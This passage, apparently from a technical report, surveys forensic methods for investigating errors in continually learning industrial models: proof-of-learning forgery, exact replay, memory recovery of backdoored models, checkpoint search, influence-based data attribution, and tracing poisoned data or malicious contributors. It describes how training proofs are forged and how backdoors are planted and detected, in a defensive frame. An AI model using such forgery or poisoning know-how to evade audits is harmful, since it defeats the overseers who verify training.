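Forging a proof can take less computation than training the model, contrary to what Jia and colleagues argued. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described attacks that, in most of its tests, took less computation than the baselines and left smaller errors on replay. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) objected that the existing attacks either failed on replay or worked only against weakened versions of the check. It then presented forgeries that passed under different settings with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed, and argued that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

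The worst kind of forgery for an investigator lists different training data but produces the same model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the model then seems both to have learned from an example and never to have used it. A supplier could present a false record that omits the harmful batch but still reproduces the model when replayed.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combined several checks that together countered all the attacks published by then. Some look for unusual jumps in the model's error during training and in the distance between checkpoints. Another compares the replay error with how far training moved the model's parameters. If training moved them by 10 units and the replay ends 0.1 away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 1 per cent. If training moved them by only 0.2, the same gap is 50 per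 cent, and the replay does little to confirm the training record.

Even a perfect proof would have missed the false tank readings, because the monitor really did learn from them.

### Replacing tolerance with exact replay

The permitted distance between checkpoint and replay is a weak point because a small deliberate change can fit inside it. But the distance can't be zero on ordinary hardware, because different chips can calculate different results from the same numbers. *Hawkeye* gives an example in which one NVIDIA chip calculates 0 and another calculates 0.0020.

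Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model for exact replay, so checking it needs no tolerance. They publish a hash of the model's state at every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Nobody could repeat the whole run on a home computer, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. If the training had used an undisclosed batch, the volunteer's hash for that step would not match the published one. The check would miss false records in the disclosed data, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove bias, though it does establish which data the model learned from.

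Hashing took about 6 seconds a step and cut training speed on six machines by 22 per cent, because the program had to copy the parameters out of graphics memory each time. For the small recurrent network in the table, a hash would take well under a second. A plant would find it harder to replace its training software with operations that always add numbers in the same order.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to check training on older graphics chips. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. The protected area keeps the official copy of the model while the graphics chip does the heavy calculation. The protected area repeats a step at moments the chip's operator can't predict, and stops the training if its result differs too much from the chip's.

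Secret spot checks are good at catching repeated cheating. If they cover 1 per cent of steps, the chance of catching someone who falsifies m steps is

$$1 - 0.99^m$$

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one falsified step is 95 per cent when 299 are falsified, but only 1 per cent when one is. A backdoor may need only a few poisoned examples, so plant operators worried about a single bad update should check every update.

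### Rebuilding a model from memory

All these methods require preparation before a failure. *AI Psychiatry* addresses cases in which investigators arrive afterwards and have no copy of the model. The original file may be encrypted or stored on a server in another country. Even if investigators get the file, it may lack updates made since installation, because these exist only in the running machine's memory until the program saves them.

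Oygenblik and colleagues built a tool, AiP, that recovers such a model in five steps:

1. An investigator copies the computer's main memory and then the memory of its graphics chip.
2. AiP finds the running Python program and the list of active objects that Python maintains in order to free unused memory.
3. It searches this list for an object with the structure of a neural network, and reads off the names and dimensions of the layers.
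4. It matches each layer with the block of memory that contains its parameters.
5. It copies the parameters into an empty model of the same structure on the investigator's own computer.

The fourth step is the difficult one. Graphics memory holds long runs of numbers with no markers between layers. The layers' addresses and dimensions are in main memory, so AiP needs both copies. Main memory also contains remnants of deleted objects that look like real layers. AiP rejects these by checking names, dimensions and addresses, and whether any part of the program still refers to the object. In one case it had to reject 849 of them.

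AiP recovered all 30 models in a test of five network designs in three versions each of two common software packages, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Each recovered model had the same accuracy on test data as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours.

They also tested two models that were learning at the time. If a model updated between the copying of main memory and graphics memory, the recovered model could mix two versions, but all 20 recovered models matched the running ones in accuracy. The researchers copied the memory every five minutes and introduced poisoned pictures partway through. Between two successive copies, one model went from misreading almost none of the pictures with the trigger to misreading 97.9 per cent of them, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Investigators with copies taken every five minutes could tell when the poisoning took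 effect to within five minutes.

### The traffic-sign investigation

The study's main demonstration is a simulated inquiry into a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The car's model had passed tests for backdoors before delivery and then kept learning on the road. The researchers trained two kinds of network on traffic signs with four kinds of trigger. For each combination, they poisoned 0, 6, 10 or 16 per cent of the pictures in the later training, so that the model would read signs with the trigger as speed limits. They then resumed training on clean pictures before copying the memory.

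One hypothetical investigator used a black-box test, which relies only on the model's inputs and outputs. The other recovered the model with AiP and used a white-box test, which also uses the model's parameters. The white-box test identified the speed-limit class in every poisoned model, while the black-box test did not identify it in any.

The paper reports 32 correct detections in its text, but its table of results supports only 24. The researchers tested 32 models, combining two networks, four triggers and four poisoning rates. Eight of these models had no poison, and the white-box test flagged nothing in them. In four of the 24 poisoned models, the test also flagged a second, unpoisoned class, although the researchers could distinguish these false alarms by their weaker signals.

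The corrected result is still 24 to 0, and the white-box test took about an hour and a half per model, compared with 41 to 58 hours for the black-box test. But the study compares only one test of each type. The black-box test raises an alarm at a score of 4.0, and the poisoned class never scored above 2.572. A lower threshold might have caught some of the backdoors, but with more false alarms.

The table lists no testing time for any of the eight clean models, and eight are too few to measure a false alarm rate. The false alarm rate matters because many of the planted backdoors hardly worked. In one poisoned model, the trigger succeeded on only 1.3 per cent of pictures, yet the white-box test flagged the class as confidently as it did where the trigger succeeded on 99 per cent. An investigator who found a backdoor that weak would have poor grounds for blaming it for a crash.

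The model that AiP recovers can also differ from the one that erred, because AiP recovers the model as it was when someone copied the memory. In the simulation, the backdoors were still detectable after further training on clean pictures. But forgetting can erase other errors within a few updates, so the memory copy is most useful if somebody pauses learning as soon as they notice the error.

### Recovering the program as well

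If a supplier has written its own layers, an investigator needs both the parameters and the code that specifies how the layers use them. *Achieving Zen*, presented in February 2026, describes a second tool, ZEN, that recovers this code from main memory. Python translates a program into an intermediate form before running it, and ZEN collects this form for every function in memory. It then selects the functions that the model's layers use. In a simulated inquiry into a drone, this reduced 59,054 functions to 342.

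ZEN next compares the model's structure and code with a library of well-known models, since companies often adapt a public model instead of writing a new one. It identified the drone's model as a modified version of YOLOv5, a public object detector. It then applied the recovered changes to an ordinary copy of YOLOv5, and the rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the drone's.

ZEN identified and rebuilt all 21 models in the evaluation, 14 of which were customised versions of the other seven. In one customised model, 83 per cent of the functions differed from those in the public original. The alternative of exporting only the recovered structure and parameters to a standard file format worked for just one of the customised models. ZEN could also help an inquiry by letting a plant compare the recovered code with the supplier's official release and find alterations that checking the parameters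 would not reveal.

The perfect score is less impressive because the right ancestor was always in the library. Oygenblik and colleagues did not report how ZEN performs on a model whose ancestor is missing from it. ZEN also runs the model in the ancestor's software environment rather than the original one, so small differences in arithmetic are possible. These could matter if the disputed output was close to an alarm limit.

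### Obstacles in plants

Neither tool has been shown to work on plant equipment. Both sets of experiments used ordinary Linux computers with graphics chips and models written in Python. Extending ZEN to C or C++ programs would take further engineering. Other researchers have built tools that copy the memory of industrial controllers, so copying may be feasible on plant equipment, but somebody would still have to write software that finds a model in the copied memory.

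Copying can disturb the process. The 2024 study's method for copying graphics memory stops the program during the copy. This is harmless for a maintenance model that runs overnight, but if the model runs a control loop, operators would first have to take over by hand. A trusted execution environment, which uses protected hardware to prevent tampering with a model's training, may also prevent investigators from copying the model.

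Restarting the computer is a natural response to a malfunctioning system, but it is also the easiest way to lose the evidence. A restart erases the working memory, and the program may then load the last saved version or the supplier's original. The error stops and production resumes, but the model that caused the error no longer exists. Staff can avoid this by pausing updates and then saving a checkpoint or copying the memory before they restart. If safety requires an immediate restart, only automatic checkpoints made beforehand can preserve evidence of the model's state.

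Plant logs often contain fewer readings than they seem to. To save space, many data historians store a new value only when the reading has changed by more than a set amount. If that amount is 5 mm, a level that falls by 1 mm a night is recorded as a series of steps, and the stored value is up to several millimetres too high between steps. If the monitor received the original readings, an investigator who replays the stored ones will calculate different averages and may get an alarm that never sounded at the time, or miss one that did. The plant can prevent this by storing exactly what the model received.

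The supplier of a proprietary system may hold the checkpoints and training records, and may also have the most to lose from an inquiry. A contract can require the supplier to deposit encrypted checkpoints with a third party after each update and to give the plant their hashes. This keeps the model secret and lets the plant later verify that the version it receives for an investigation is the one that was running.

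## Tracing an error to an update and its training data

If a plant has kept its checkpoints, investigators can look for the first version of the model that made the error, and then for the training data that made the error more likely. These searches can identify the data responsible, but investigators need further evidence from the plant to find out why those data were wrong.

### Searching the checkpoints

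Suppose a plant has 200 versions of a model and the last one makes the error. Binary search starts by running the input that led to the error through version 100. If that version makes the error, the first faulty version is among the first 100. Otherwise, it is among the rest. Each test halves the range, and 2^8 is 256, so searching 200 versions takes at most 8 tests.

In the tank example, investigators could ask which night's version of the monitor was the first to accept a reading 200 mm too low. The versions of nights 100, 150, 175, 187 and 193 all raise an alarm at such a reading. Version 196 does not, and versions 194 and 195 do, so the answer is night 196. The arithmetic agrees. On night t the monitor's mean is t − 15.5 mm below its original value, so the difference is

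$$200 - (t - 15.5) = 215.5 - t \text{ mm}$$

The mean first fell below the 20 mm limit on night 196, but the drift began on day 1. The last update before that night lowered the mean by 1 mm, as had each of the previous 160 or so, and its data were not unusual. The search found when the mean crossed the limit, but this is little evidence of what caused the drift.

Investigators learn more by plotting the difference for every version. In this case it shrinks by about 1 mm a night for months, which points to a gradual cause, because a single bad batch would produce a sudden step.

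Binary search also assumes that the error persists once it has appeared. Suppose the investigators test a reading 25 mm too low instead. The versions of nights 18 to 60 accept it, but by night 61 the mean has fallen to more than 20 mm below this reading, so the alarm sounds again. Someone who tested only the latest version would conclude that the monitor handled such readings correctly. For a small model, testing all 200 versions is safer and takes a computer less than a second. Binary search is more useful when each test is slow, for example because investigators first have to rebuild the version by replaying its updates.

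### Retraining without one example

The most direct method of data attribution is to train the model again without one example and see how its output changes. If A(D) is the model trained on dataset D and L is its loss on the disputed case, the leave-one-out influence of example z is

$$I(z) = L\bigl(A(D \setminus z)\bigr) - L\bigl(A(D)\bigr)$$

Investigators can measure this loss against the wrong output, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to make the error. A positive influence then means that the training example made the error more likely.

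This calculation takes little computation for a simple soft sensor. Leaving out each of the Slovnaft refinery's 621 laboratory results in turn means fitting 621 straight lines. A large network with 67,000 training examples would need 67,000 complete trainings, which is impractical for almost everyone.

Leaving out one example at a time can also miss the cause when several examples have the same effect. On night 200, the tank monitor's alarm stays silent no matter which one of its 30 stored readings investigators leave out. If they leave out the latest five and extend the window back to older readings, the difference rises from 15.5 to 20.5 mm and the alarm sounds.

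The influence of an example also depends on when the model learned from it. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new value. The values 10, 20 and 10 bring it to 5, 12.5 and 11.25. Without the first 10 it would end at 10, and without the last 10 it would end at 12.5, so the first 10 raised the final result and the last 10 lowered it.

### Estimating influence without retraining

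Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect of leaving out an example from the final model alone:

$$I(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\text{test})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here n is the number of training examples, the two gradients are for the disputed case and example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. The formula assumes that training has settled at one best solution that doesn't depend on the order of the data, so it gives both copies of the value 10 above the same score. A continually learning model rarely satisfies this assumption, because new data keep changing the model.

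TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, follows the training instead. For every update t that used example z, it multiplies the learning rate by the product of the two gradients at that moment, and adds up the results:

$$I(z) \approx \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\,\nabla L(w_t, z) \cdot \nabla L(w_t, \text{test})$$

B is the batch of examples in each update, which here contains one example. The product is positive when the two gradients point the same way, which means that learning from z also brings the model closer to the disputed output.

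Suppose a model's only parameter, w, starts at the correct value, 0, and the model then makes two updates on false readings of 10 and 20, with a learning rate of 0.1. Investigators choose 20 as the wrong output and use the test loss ½(20 − w)² to measure how strongly each reading pulled the model upwards.

In the first update, the training gradient is 0 − 10 = −10 and the test gradient is 0 − 20 = −20, so the TracIn score is 0.1 × 200 = 20. The model moves to 1. In the second update both gradients are −19, so the score is 36.1, and the model moves to 2.9.

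Retraining without the first reading would leave the model at 2 instead of 2.9 and raise the test loss from 146.2 to 162, so the reading's true influence is 15.8. TracIn overestimates this influence because the second reading would have moved the model further if the first had not already moved it part of the way.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use an estimate that accounts for these later updates. If the model learned from z in update s, and T is the total number of updates, the influence is approximately

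$$I(z) \approx \eta_s\,\nabla L(w_T, \text{test})^\top \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla L(w_s, z)$$

In the bracket, I is the identity matrix and H is the curvature of the loss in each later update. Every later update multiplies the effect of z by one such factor, usually shrinking it. The example has one later update, with a factor of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The final test gradient is −17.1, so the estimate for the first reading is 0.1 × 17.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 15.4, close to the true 15.8.

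| Method | First reading (10) | Second reading (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 60.7 | 146.2 |
| TracIn | 20.0 | 36.1 |
| Estimate with later updates | 15.4 | 32.5 |
| Actual retraining | 15.8 | 34.3 |

All the methods rank the second reading highest. The influence function's scores are about four times too large because the model is still far from the end of training after two small updates.

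### Cost and agreement with retraining

Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on a small network that classified handwritten digits. They left out one picture at a time, either from the last of three passes through the data or from all three, and kept everything else the same. In both cases, their estimates ranked the pictures much as retraining did. The ranking from influence functions hardly matched retraining, and it was the same in both cases because the formula doesn't account for when the model used a picture.

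The method is also practical for larger models. On a language model with 410 million parameters, it needed 171 gigabytes of storage, about as much as the most efficient version of influence functions, and processed 668 training examples a second, compared with 42 for that version. However, the training program must save compressed gradients as it runs, so a plant would have to set this up before any error occurs. The formula also applies only to the plain gradient rule. Wang and colleagues use it as an approximation for more complicated training algorithms such as Adam, but the close match with retraining was observed in a small model trained with the plain rule.

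In the language model, examples from the very beginning and from the later part of training had the most influence on the final version. An example lost most of its influence when later examples resembled it. This suggests that in a plant, the influence of false records of ordinary operation may fade within weeks as the model trains on correct ones, while false records of a yearly start-up could affect the model until the next one.

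The most influential training example isn't always the one most similar to the error. In another test, the disputed text was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game. After the first pass through the data, the training text ranked most influential was about the history of war. The copy ranked first only after the second and third passes. Investigators who look only for records that resemble the error may therefore overlook more influential ones.

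### Finding poisoned examples

Poison tracing methods start from a reported error and try to identify the falsified training data that caused it. Poison Forensics, published in 2022, does this by elimination. It needs the model, the training data and the misclassified input. It groups the training examples by their gradients and adjusts the model to approximately "unlearn" one group. If the error remains unchanged, the method rules out that group and repeats this with the rest until it can rule out no more.

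In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) use influence scores instead, but first correct a weakness in them. They trained networks on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The networks then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, so the 150 mislabelled zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four existing methods they tried consistently ranked those zeros highest, and influence functions ranked pictures of frogs above them.

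The reason is that the networks learned the zeros quickly. An example the model already gets right has a small loss and therefore a small gradient, which makes its influence score small too. Suppose the disputed case has the gradient (1, 0). A well-learned poisoned example with the gradient (0.01, 0) scores 0.01, while an unrelated example with the gradient (3, 4) scores 3. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, so that only the direction counts. The scores become 1 and 0.6, and the poisoned example comes first. Their main method, GAS, adds these corrected scores over a set of checkpoints:

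$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t, z) \cdot \nabla L(w_t, \text{test})}{\|\nabla L(w_t, z)\|\,\|\nabla L(w_t, \text{test})\|}$$

GAS scores every example at every checkpoint, whether or not the model was learning from it at the time. Hammoudeh and Lowd regard this as an advantage, because identical examples should have the same influence on average when the data come in random order. Wang and colleagues instead want a score that depends on when the model used the example. GAS suits a search for data that would mislead most models trained on them. An inquiry at a plant concerns one particular model, trained on data that arrived in calendar order, so the order matters.

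Hammoudeh and Lowd build GAS into a procedure called FIT, which scores every training example against each suspicious output and looks for outputs with an unusually large group of highly influential examples. For the most suspicious output, it removes the examples with the most extreme scores, retrains the model, and repeats this until the model no longer makes the error. The table gives the results for four published attacks.

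| Attack | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Backdoor in pictures | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Poisoned text | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Poisoned pictures | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

Removing the data behind one error also prevented most others. In the speech test, the backdoor's success rate on other recordings fell from 100 to 4.7 per cent.

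These results depend on poisoned examples being rare. They made up at most a few per cent of the data in each test, and Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the method may fail if the share is about a tenth, because the poisoned examples no longer stand out. A gauge that has misread for months would cause the same problem, since most of the recent data would be wrong.

### Finding who supplied the data

When several plants or suppliers contribute data to a shared model, investigators may want to know whose data caused an error. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) adapts GAS for this purpose. During training, UTrace saves the model's parameters at chosen checkpoints, along with a compressed gradient for each example. After an error, it scores every example, averages each contributor's highest scores (the top 32 worked well in the image tests), and ranks the contributors by that average.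 It uses only the highest scores because averaging all of them would hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of good ones.

UTrace doesn't need the original data at that stage, which would help a plant that has to delete them. Rose and colleagues designed it for contributors who keep their data secret from one another, and the cryptography this requires takes a lot of computing time. In one test with images, preparation took between 374 and 1,372 hours on a local network, depending on the level of protection, and each inquiry then took up to 217 seconds. Companies that share their data openly could avoid most of this computing time.

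UTrace flags a contributor only if that contributor's score exceeds a threshold. Rose and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary errors by clean models, so that UTrace would wrongly flag a contributor only 0.1 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of malicious contributors that UTrace identified among ten contributors to an image classifier.

| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
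|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Hidden trigger with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Attack on one chosen picture, with correct labels | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to biased data, because an inspector who consistently mislabels one kind of defect would produce similar records. In the last row, UTrace flagged none of the four malicious contributors, but it always ranked one of them first. Investigators can use such a ranking to decide whose data to check first, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone.

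Rose and colleagues also challenge methods based on unlearning, including Poison Forensics. If two contributors supply the same poisoned examples, removing one contributor's data leaves the other's copies in place, so the error remains. Approximate unlearning can also differ considerably from real retraining, and an attacker can exploit the difference. To demonstrate this, the researchers designed an attack and tested it on an unlearning method that ranks contributors. With one malicious contributor among ten, the method scored 0.32 on a scale where 1 means the culprit always comes first. Ranking the contributors at random would score about 0.29, and UTrace scored 1.00. Against the hidden trigger, however, the unlearning method did better, scoring at least 0.98 where UTrace scored about 0.89.

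In federated learning, contributors keep their data and send only their model changes to a server, which combines them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a method for tracing errors in this setting. The server saves the model and each contributor's change at regular checkpoints. After an error, the server calculates how much each contributor's changes lowered the loss for the wrong output, much as TracIn does.

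A high score is weak evidence on its own. If the model wrongly passed a defective part as "good", a plant that honestly supplied many pictures of good parts would also score high, since its data made "good" a more likely answer for any input. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, using the same label but a neutral input such as random noise. The honest plant scores high on both inputs, whereas an attacker scores high mainly on the disputed one. The program groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and flags the groups whose second score is low relative to the first.

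Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics classified 95 to 100 per cent of contributors correctly. When it used only the first score, it wrongly flagged 10 of 80 honest contributors in a typical test. Saving 150 checkpoints for 100 contributors took about 15 gigabytes.

The researchers also adapted the method to trace individual examples in an ordinary dataset of about 20,000 pictures. Some categories had far more pictures than others, and the attacker's label was one of the common ones. Poison Forensics wrongly flagged 18.9 per cent of the clean pictures, a method that combined GAS with automatic grouping flagged 19.1 per cent, and FLForensics flagged 0.8 per cent. The comparison with GAS is partly unfair, because a tenth of the pictures were poisoned, about the level at which Hammoudeh and Lowd expect trouble. But the imbalance between categories is realistic, because most products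 in a plant are good and an attacker would probably want a defective one to be labelled "good".

None of these four methods has been tested in a working plant. The experiments used standard datasets of images, text, speech and software files, mostly with models that had stopped learning before anyone investigated their errors.

### When the error was an ordinary one

All four methods were built for errors caused by poisoning, but an investigator doesn't know the cause beforehand. Several of the methods can still produce a list of suspects when poisoning didn't cause the error.

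Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that FIT's removal step always succeeds on the examined case, because it continues until the error disappears. They also show that removing clean data can change a model's answer. In one experiment without any attack, they removed the pictures with the most influence on a test picture, and the retrained models misclassified it more often. Removing good data could make an ordinary error disappear in the same way. To guard against this, they suggest limiting how much data the program may remove before a person has to examine the case.

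Some contributor always ranks first, so UTrace depends on its threshold to avoid flagging innocent ones. FLForensics, which has no such threshold, compares each suspect group's ratio of second score to first with the overall ratio for all the suspect groups, and flags every group at or below that overall ratio. The ratios can't all be above their weighted average, so if there are any suspects, FLForensics always flags at least one group, whatever caused the error.

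In one test, the attackers' trigger was so small that it worked on only 0.1 per cent of pictures. FLForensics flagged 10 of the 80 honest contributors and none of the 20 malicious ones. The few errors were probably ordinary mistakes that the trigger had not caused, and FLForensics apparently flagged contributors whose honest data favoured the wrong label.

Jia and colleagues propose a check for whether an error comes from poisoning. If every suspect group has similar scores for the disputed input and the neutral one, the program treats the error as ordinary. In a test on 50 errors of each kind, the check recognised 96 per cent of the errors caused by poisoning and 98 per cent of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 reported errors came from poisoning, the check would flag about 19 of them and about 20 of the 980 ordinary errors, so about half of the flagged errors would be ordinary.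 Jia and colleagues also found that FLForensics doesn't work for attacks that lower a model's accuracy in general, because there is then no particular kind of input to compare with the neutral one.

### Removal and retraining as a test

Retraining without suspect data can provide good evidence that those data contributed to an error, if investigators change nothing else. They should start from the last checkpoint before the suspect data arrived and repeat the later updates with the same order, settings and random numbers. This also avoids repeating the earlier updates. If the data entered in update 150 of 200 and a checkpoint was saved just before it, investigators need to repeat at most 51 updates.

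Investigators should use evidence such as a maintenance record or a failed calibration to choose which data to remove, before they know whether removing them corrects the error. If they try one batch after another until the error disappears, they may find a batch that changed a borderline answer by chance. They can reasonably use attribution scores to choose what to test, but they then need a comparison, such as removing the same amount of ordinary data from the same period. They could repeat both trials with different random seeds. If the error disappears in 18 of 20 runs without the suspect data and in 4 of 20 without the ordinary data, the suspect data probably contributed.

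Investigators have to remove related records together. If a faulty thermometer fed two databases, removing its readings from only one may change nothing. Investigators should also test the retrained model on other cases. If the suspect records were the only ones from low-power operation, removing them may correct one error and cause many new ones.

Even a careful test shows only that the data had an effect, not that they were wrong. Suppose the plant had deliberately lowered the tank's level by 1 mm a day and the gauge had reported this accurately. If investigators removed those 200 readings from the monitor's training, the monitor's mean would stay at the old level and the alarm would sound from night 21, just as it would if they removed 200 false readings. They would need independent measurements to tell the two cases apart.

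If they have such measurements, correcting the suspect values is better than removing them, because removal changes the amount of data as well as the values. A monitor trained on the corrected levels would have raised an alarm at the gauge's reading on night 21, which shows that the false values had prevented the alarm.

A replay also uses the later data as recorded, although a different model might have changed them. If the alarm had sounded on night 21, someone would probably have cleaned or replaced the gauge, and the next 179 false readings would not have occurred. The replay can show how the other model would have responded to the recorded data, but not what would have happened in the plant.

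### Tracing a change to one part of the process

The methods so far connect the model with its data. Causal methods go one step further back and ask which part of the plant changed the data. They need a diagram of which quantities directly affect which others. If the diagram contains no loops, the distribution of all the recorded quantities X splits into one factor for each:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{direct causes of } X_i)$$

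Each factor describes one mechanism, or part of the process, such as how a reactor turns feed into product. If the feedstock changes, all the downstream readings may change, but the only factor that changes is the feedstock's own. Comparing the factors from before and after a change can therefore identify where it started, whereas comparing the readings one by one would produce a long list of affected sensors.

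Often more than one mechanism has changed. In 2021, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues proposed dividing the total change among the mechanisms with the Shapley value, the averaging rule used in feature attribution. Suppose a reactor used to multiply a feed strength of 10 by 2, giving a product concentration of 20. Now it multiplies a feed strength of 12 by 2.5, giving 30. If the feed changes first, it adds 4 and the reactor then adds 6. If the reactor changes first, each adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, the feed accounts for 4.5 of the increase and the reactor for 5.5.

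Engineers can take much of the diagram from a plant's piping and control drawings. Control loops need more care because a valve affects a level and the level affects the valve. Recording the time helps, because the level at 10:00 can affect the valve at 10:01 but not the other way round. Unrecorded quantities are a more serious problem. If nobody at the SPEAR3 accelerator had recorded the ambient temperature, the magnets or beam monitors might have seemed to change for no reason.

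In the tank example, the diagram shows the metered volume and the liquid's density as causes of the gauge's reading. The volume is the same every night. If the density has fallen and the gauge still gives the reading expected for this volume and density, the change came from the liquid. If the density is unchanged, the relation between the liquid and the reading must have changed, which points to the gauge or its connection to the historian. The comparison can't distinguish fouling from falsification, because both would change that relation.

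## How operators and the law limit and document change

Investigators have less to trace if a plant checks each update before it reaches the live model and limits how much the model can differ from a tested version. These precautions slow all learning, including learning the plant needs. European law is beginning to require some of them.

### Controlled updates

In the simplest kind of continual learning, new data change the live model as soon as they arrive. A controlled update adds several checks before the live model changes.

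New data first go into quarantine, a store that the training program cannot read. Software checks them for missing or impossible values, and engineers compare the readings with laboratory results, maintenance records and independent measurements. This delay need not reduce accuracy much. In the bioreactor study by Khuat and colleagues, retraining once a day achieved nearly as much improvement as retraining immediately.

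Quarantine can help even if nobody examines the data. Suppose the tank monitor holds each reading for five nights before adding it to its mean. The mean then trails the falling gauge by 20.5 mm instead of 15.5 mm, so the alarm sounds from night 31. For a drift of d mm a night, a window of n nights and a quarantine of q nights, the difference settles at

$$d\left(\frac{n+1}{2} + q\right)$$

But with the same quarantine, a drift of 0.97 mm a night would never trigger the alarm. A dipstick reading before the data leave quarantine would reveal either drift.

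Engineers then train a copy of the model, called the candidate, on the data they have released. The live model keeps running unchanged, so a bad batch of data can damage only the candidate.

The candidate must then pass fixed test cases with known answers, including rare conditions and past failures. For the tank, one test might require a reading 25 mm below the original level to raise the alarm. The monitor would fail this test on night 18, when its mean has fallen by 5.1 mm. If the plant rejected that update and all later ones, the alarm would sound on night 25.

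Engineers should set a fixed standard for these tests instead of comparing each candidate model only with the current one. If they accept any candidate that is at most half a percentage point less accurate than the current model, 26 fortnightly updates could lower accuracy from 95 to 82 per cent without any being rejected. The fixed test cases also need occasional revision, because a change of feedstock can make an old answer wrong. Whoever removes a case should record why, since a bad update that would have failed that case could then pass.

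A candidate model that passes its tests then runs beside the current model for a while. It receives the same live inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs. Two laboratory results a day give 60 comparisons in a month. If the candidate makes a serious error in 1 case in 20, those comparisons have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 45 per cent if the rate is 1 in 100. Running the models side by side also can't show how the plant would respond to the candidate's outputs, so engineers may try the candidate on one production line before the others.

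Someone other than the person who trained the candidate should then approve or reject it. The approval should include the candidate's hash, so nobody can later substitute a different file. Approval is a weak check if it becomes routine, as it may after 50 harmless updates in a row.

Finally, the plant needs to be able to return to an earlier version, which is called rollback. A rollback has to restore the model together with the matching preprocessing settings and stored memory. The previous version may be no better than the current one. In the tank example, the previous night's mean differs by only 1 mm, so the plant would need a version from before day 1. It would also have to remove the false readings or pause learning. Otherwise the monitor would recalculate its mean from the last 30 readings the next night and undo the rollback.

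### A fixed reference model

A fixed reference model, which never learns, runs beside the learning model and shows how far the plant's readings, or the learning model's outputs, have moved from a known starting point. For the tank, the reference could be the mean of the 30 readings before day 1. Comparing the gauge with this mean would raise an alarm on night 21, when the gauge reads 21 mm too low.

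The alarm would sound on the same night if the gauge were accurate and the plant had deliberately lowered the filling level by 1 mm a day. Staff can tell the two cases apart with a dipstick, which is much less trouble than an overfilled tank. But if they accept the current reading as the new reference after each alarm, the alarm will sound every 21 nights, nine times by night 200, and the tank will still overfill.

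A reference is also only as good as its data. For example, the results from the Crystal River nuclear plant depended heavily on how many days of clean data the researchers used.

As a compromise, operators can let a model learn within fixed limits. Suppose the tank monitor's mean may move at most 40 mm from its original value. The mean reaches that limit after 56 nights of drift, and the alarm sounds on night 61. The plant could gradually lower the filling level by up to 60 mm without causing a false alarm. However, the gauge can also be wrong by 60 mm before the alarm sounds, so engineers have to choose the limit based on how large an error the tank can tolerate.

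### Evidence for these controls

Experiments have tested some of these steps separately. The arc-welding study described earlier suggests that a plant can update a model only when the data look new and still lose little accuracy in the long run. But most of the alarms that the automatic check for poisoned batches raised for the subtler attack were false. Neither experiment tested a whole sequence of controls in a working plant.

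A failure outside machine learning shows why one check is not enough. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection data to Windows computers around the world. A bug in an automated test had let the file pass. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent this kind of data to all customers at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand because they could no longer start normally and fetch the correction.

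The file contained no learned model, but a plant could make the same mistake if it tested new software carefully but let new data change a model unchecked. A staged release would probably have limited the damage to the first group of computers. Rollback alone could not have done this, because it depended on machines that no longer worked.

### Advice from cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published guidance that recommends many of these controls for operational technology. The guidance treats drift as a safety risk as well as a loss of accuracy, and names changes to the production process as one cause. It advises operators to establish a known good state and limits for safe behaviour, so that they can tell when to restore a system from a backup, and to test AI systems on separate equipment before using them in production.

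In its guidance, CISA encourages operators to explore interpretable models and explanation tools, because models that people can't understand take longer to repair and are harder to audit. But CISA says it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for operational technology.

For a predictive maintenance system, the recommended audit trail contains all operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. The example does not mention the model version, without which an investigator may be unable to reproduce an output. A more unusual recommendation is for logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. In a case like Oldsmar, where nobody could establish who had changed a setting, this would help show whether an AI system had done it. It would not distinguish an operator from an intruder using the operator's account.

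CISA also advises plants to negotiate contracts that make suppliers:

- explain what AI their products contain and where its models run
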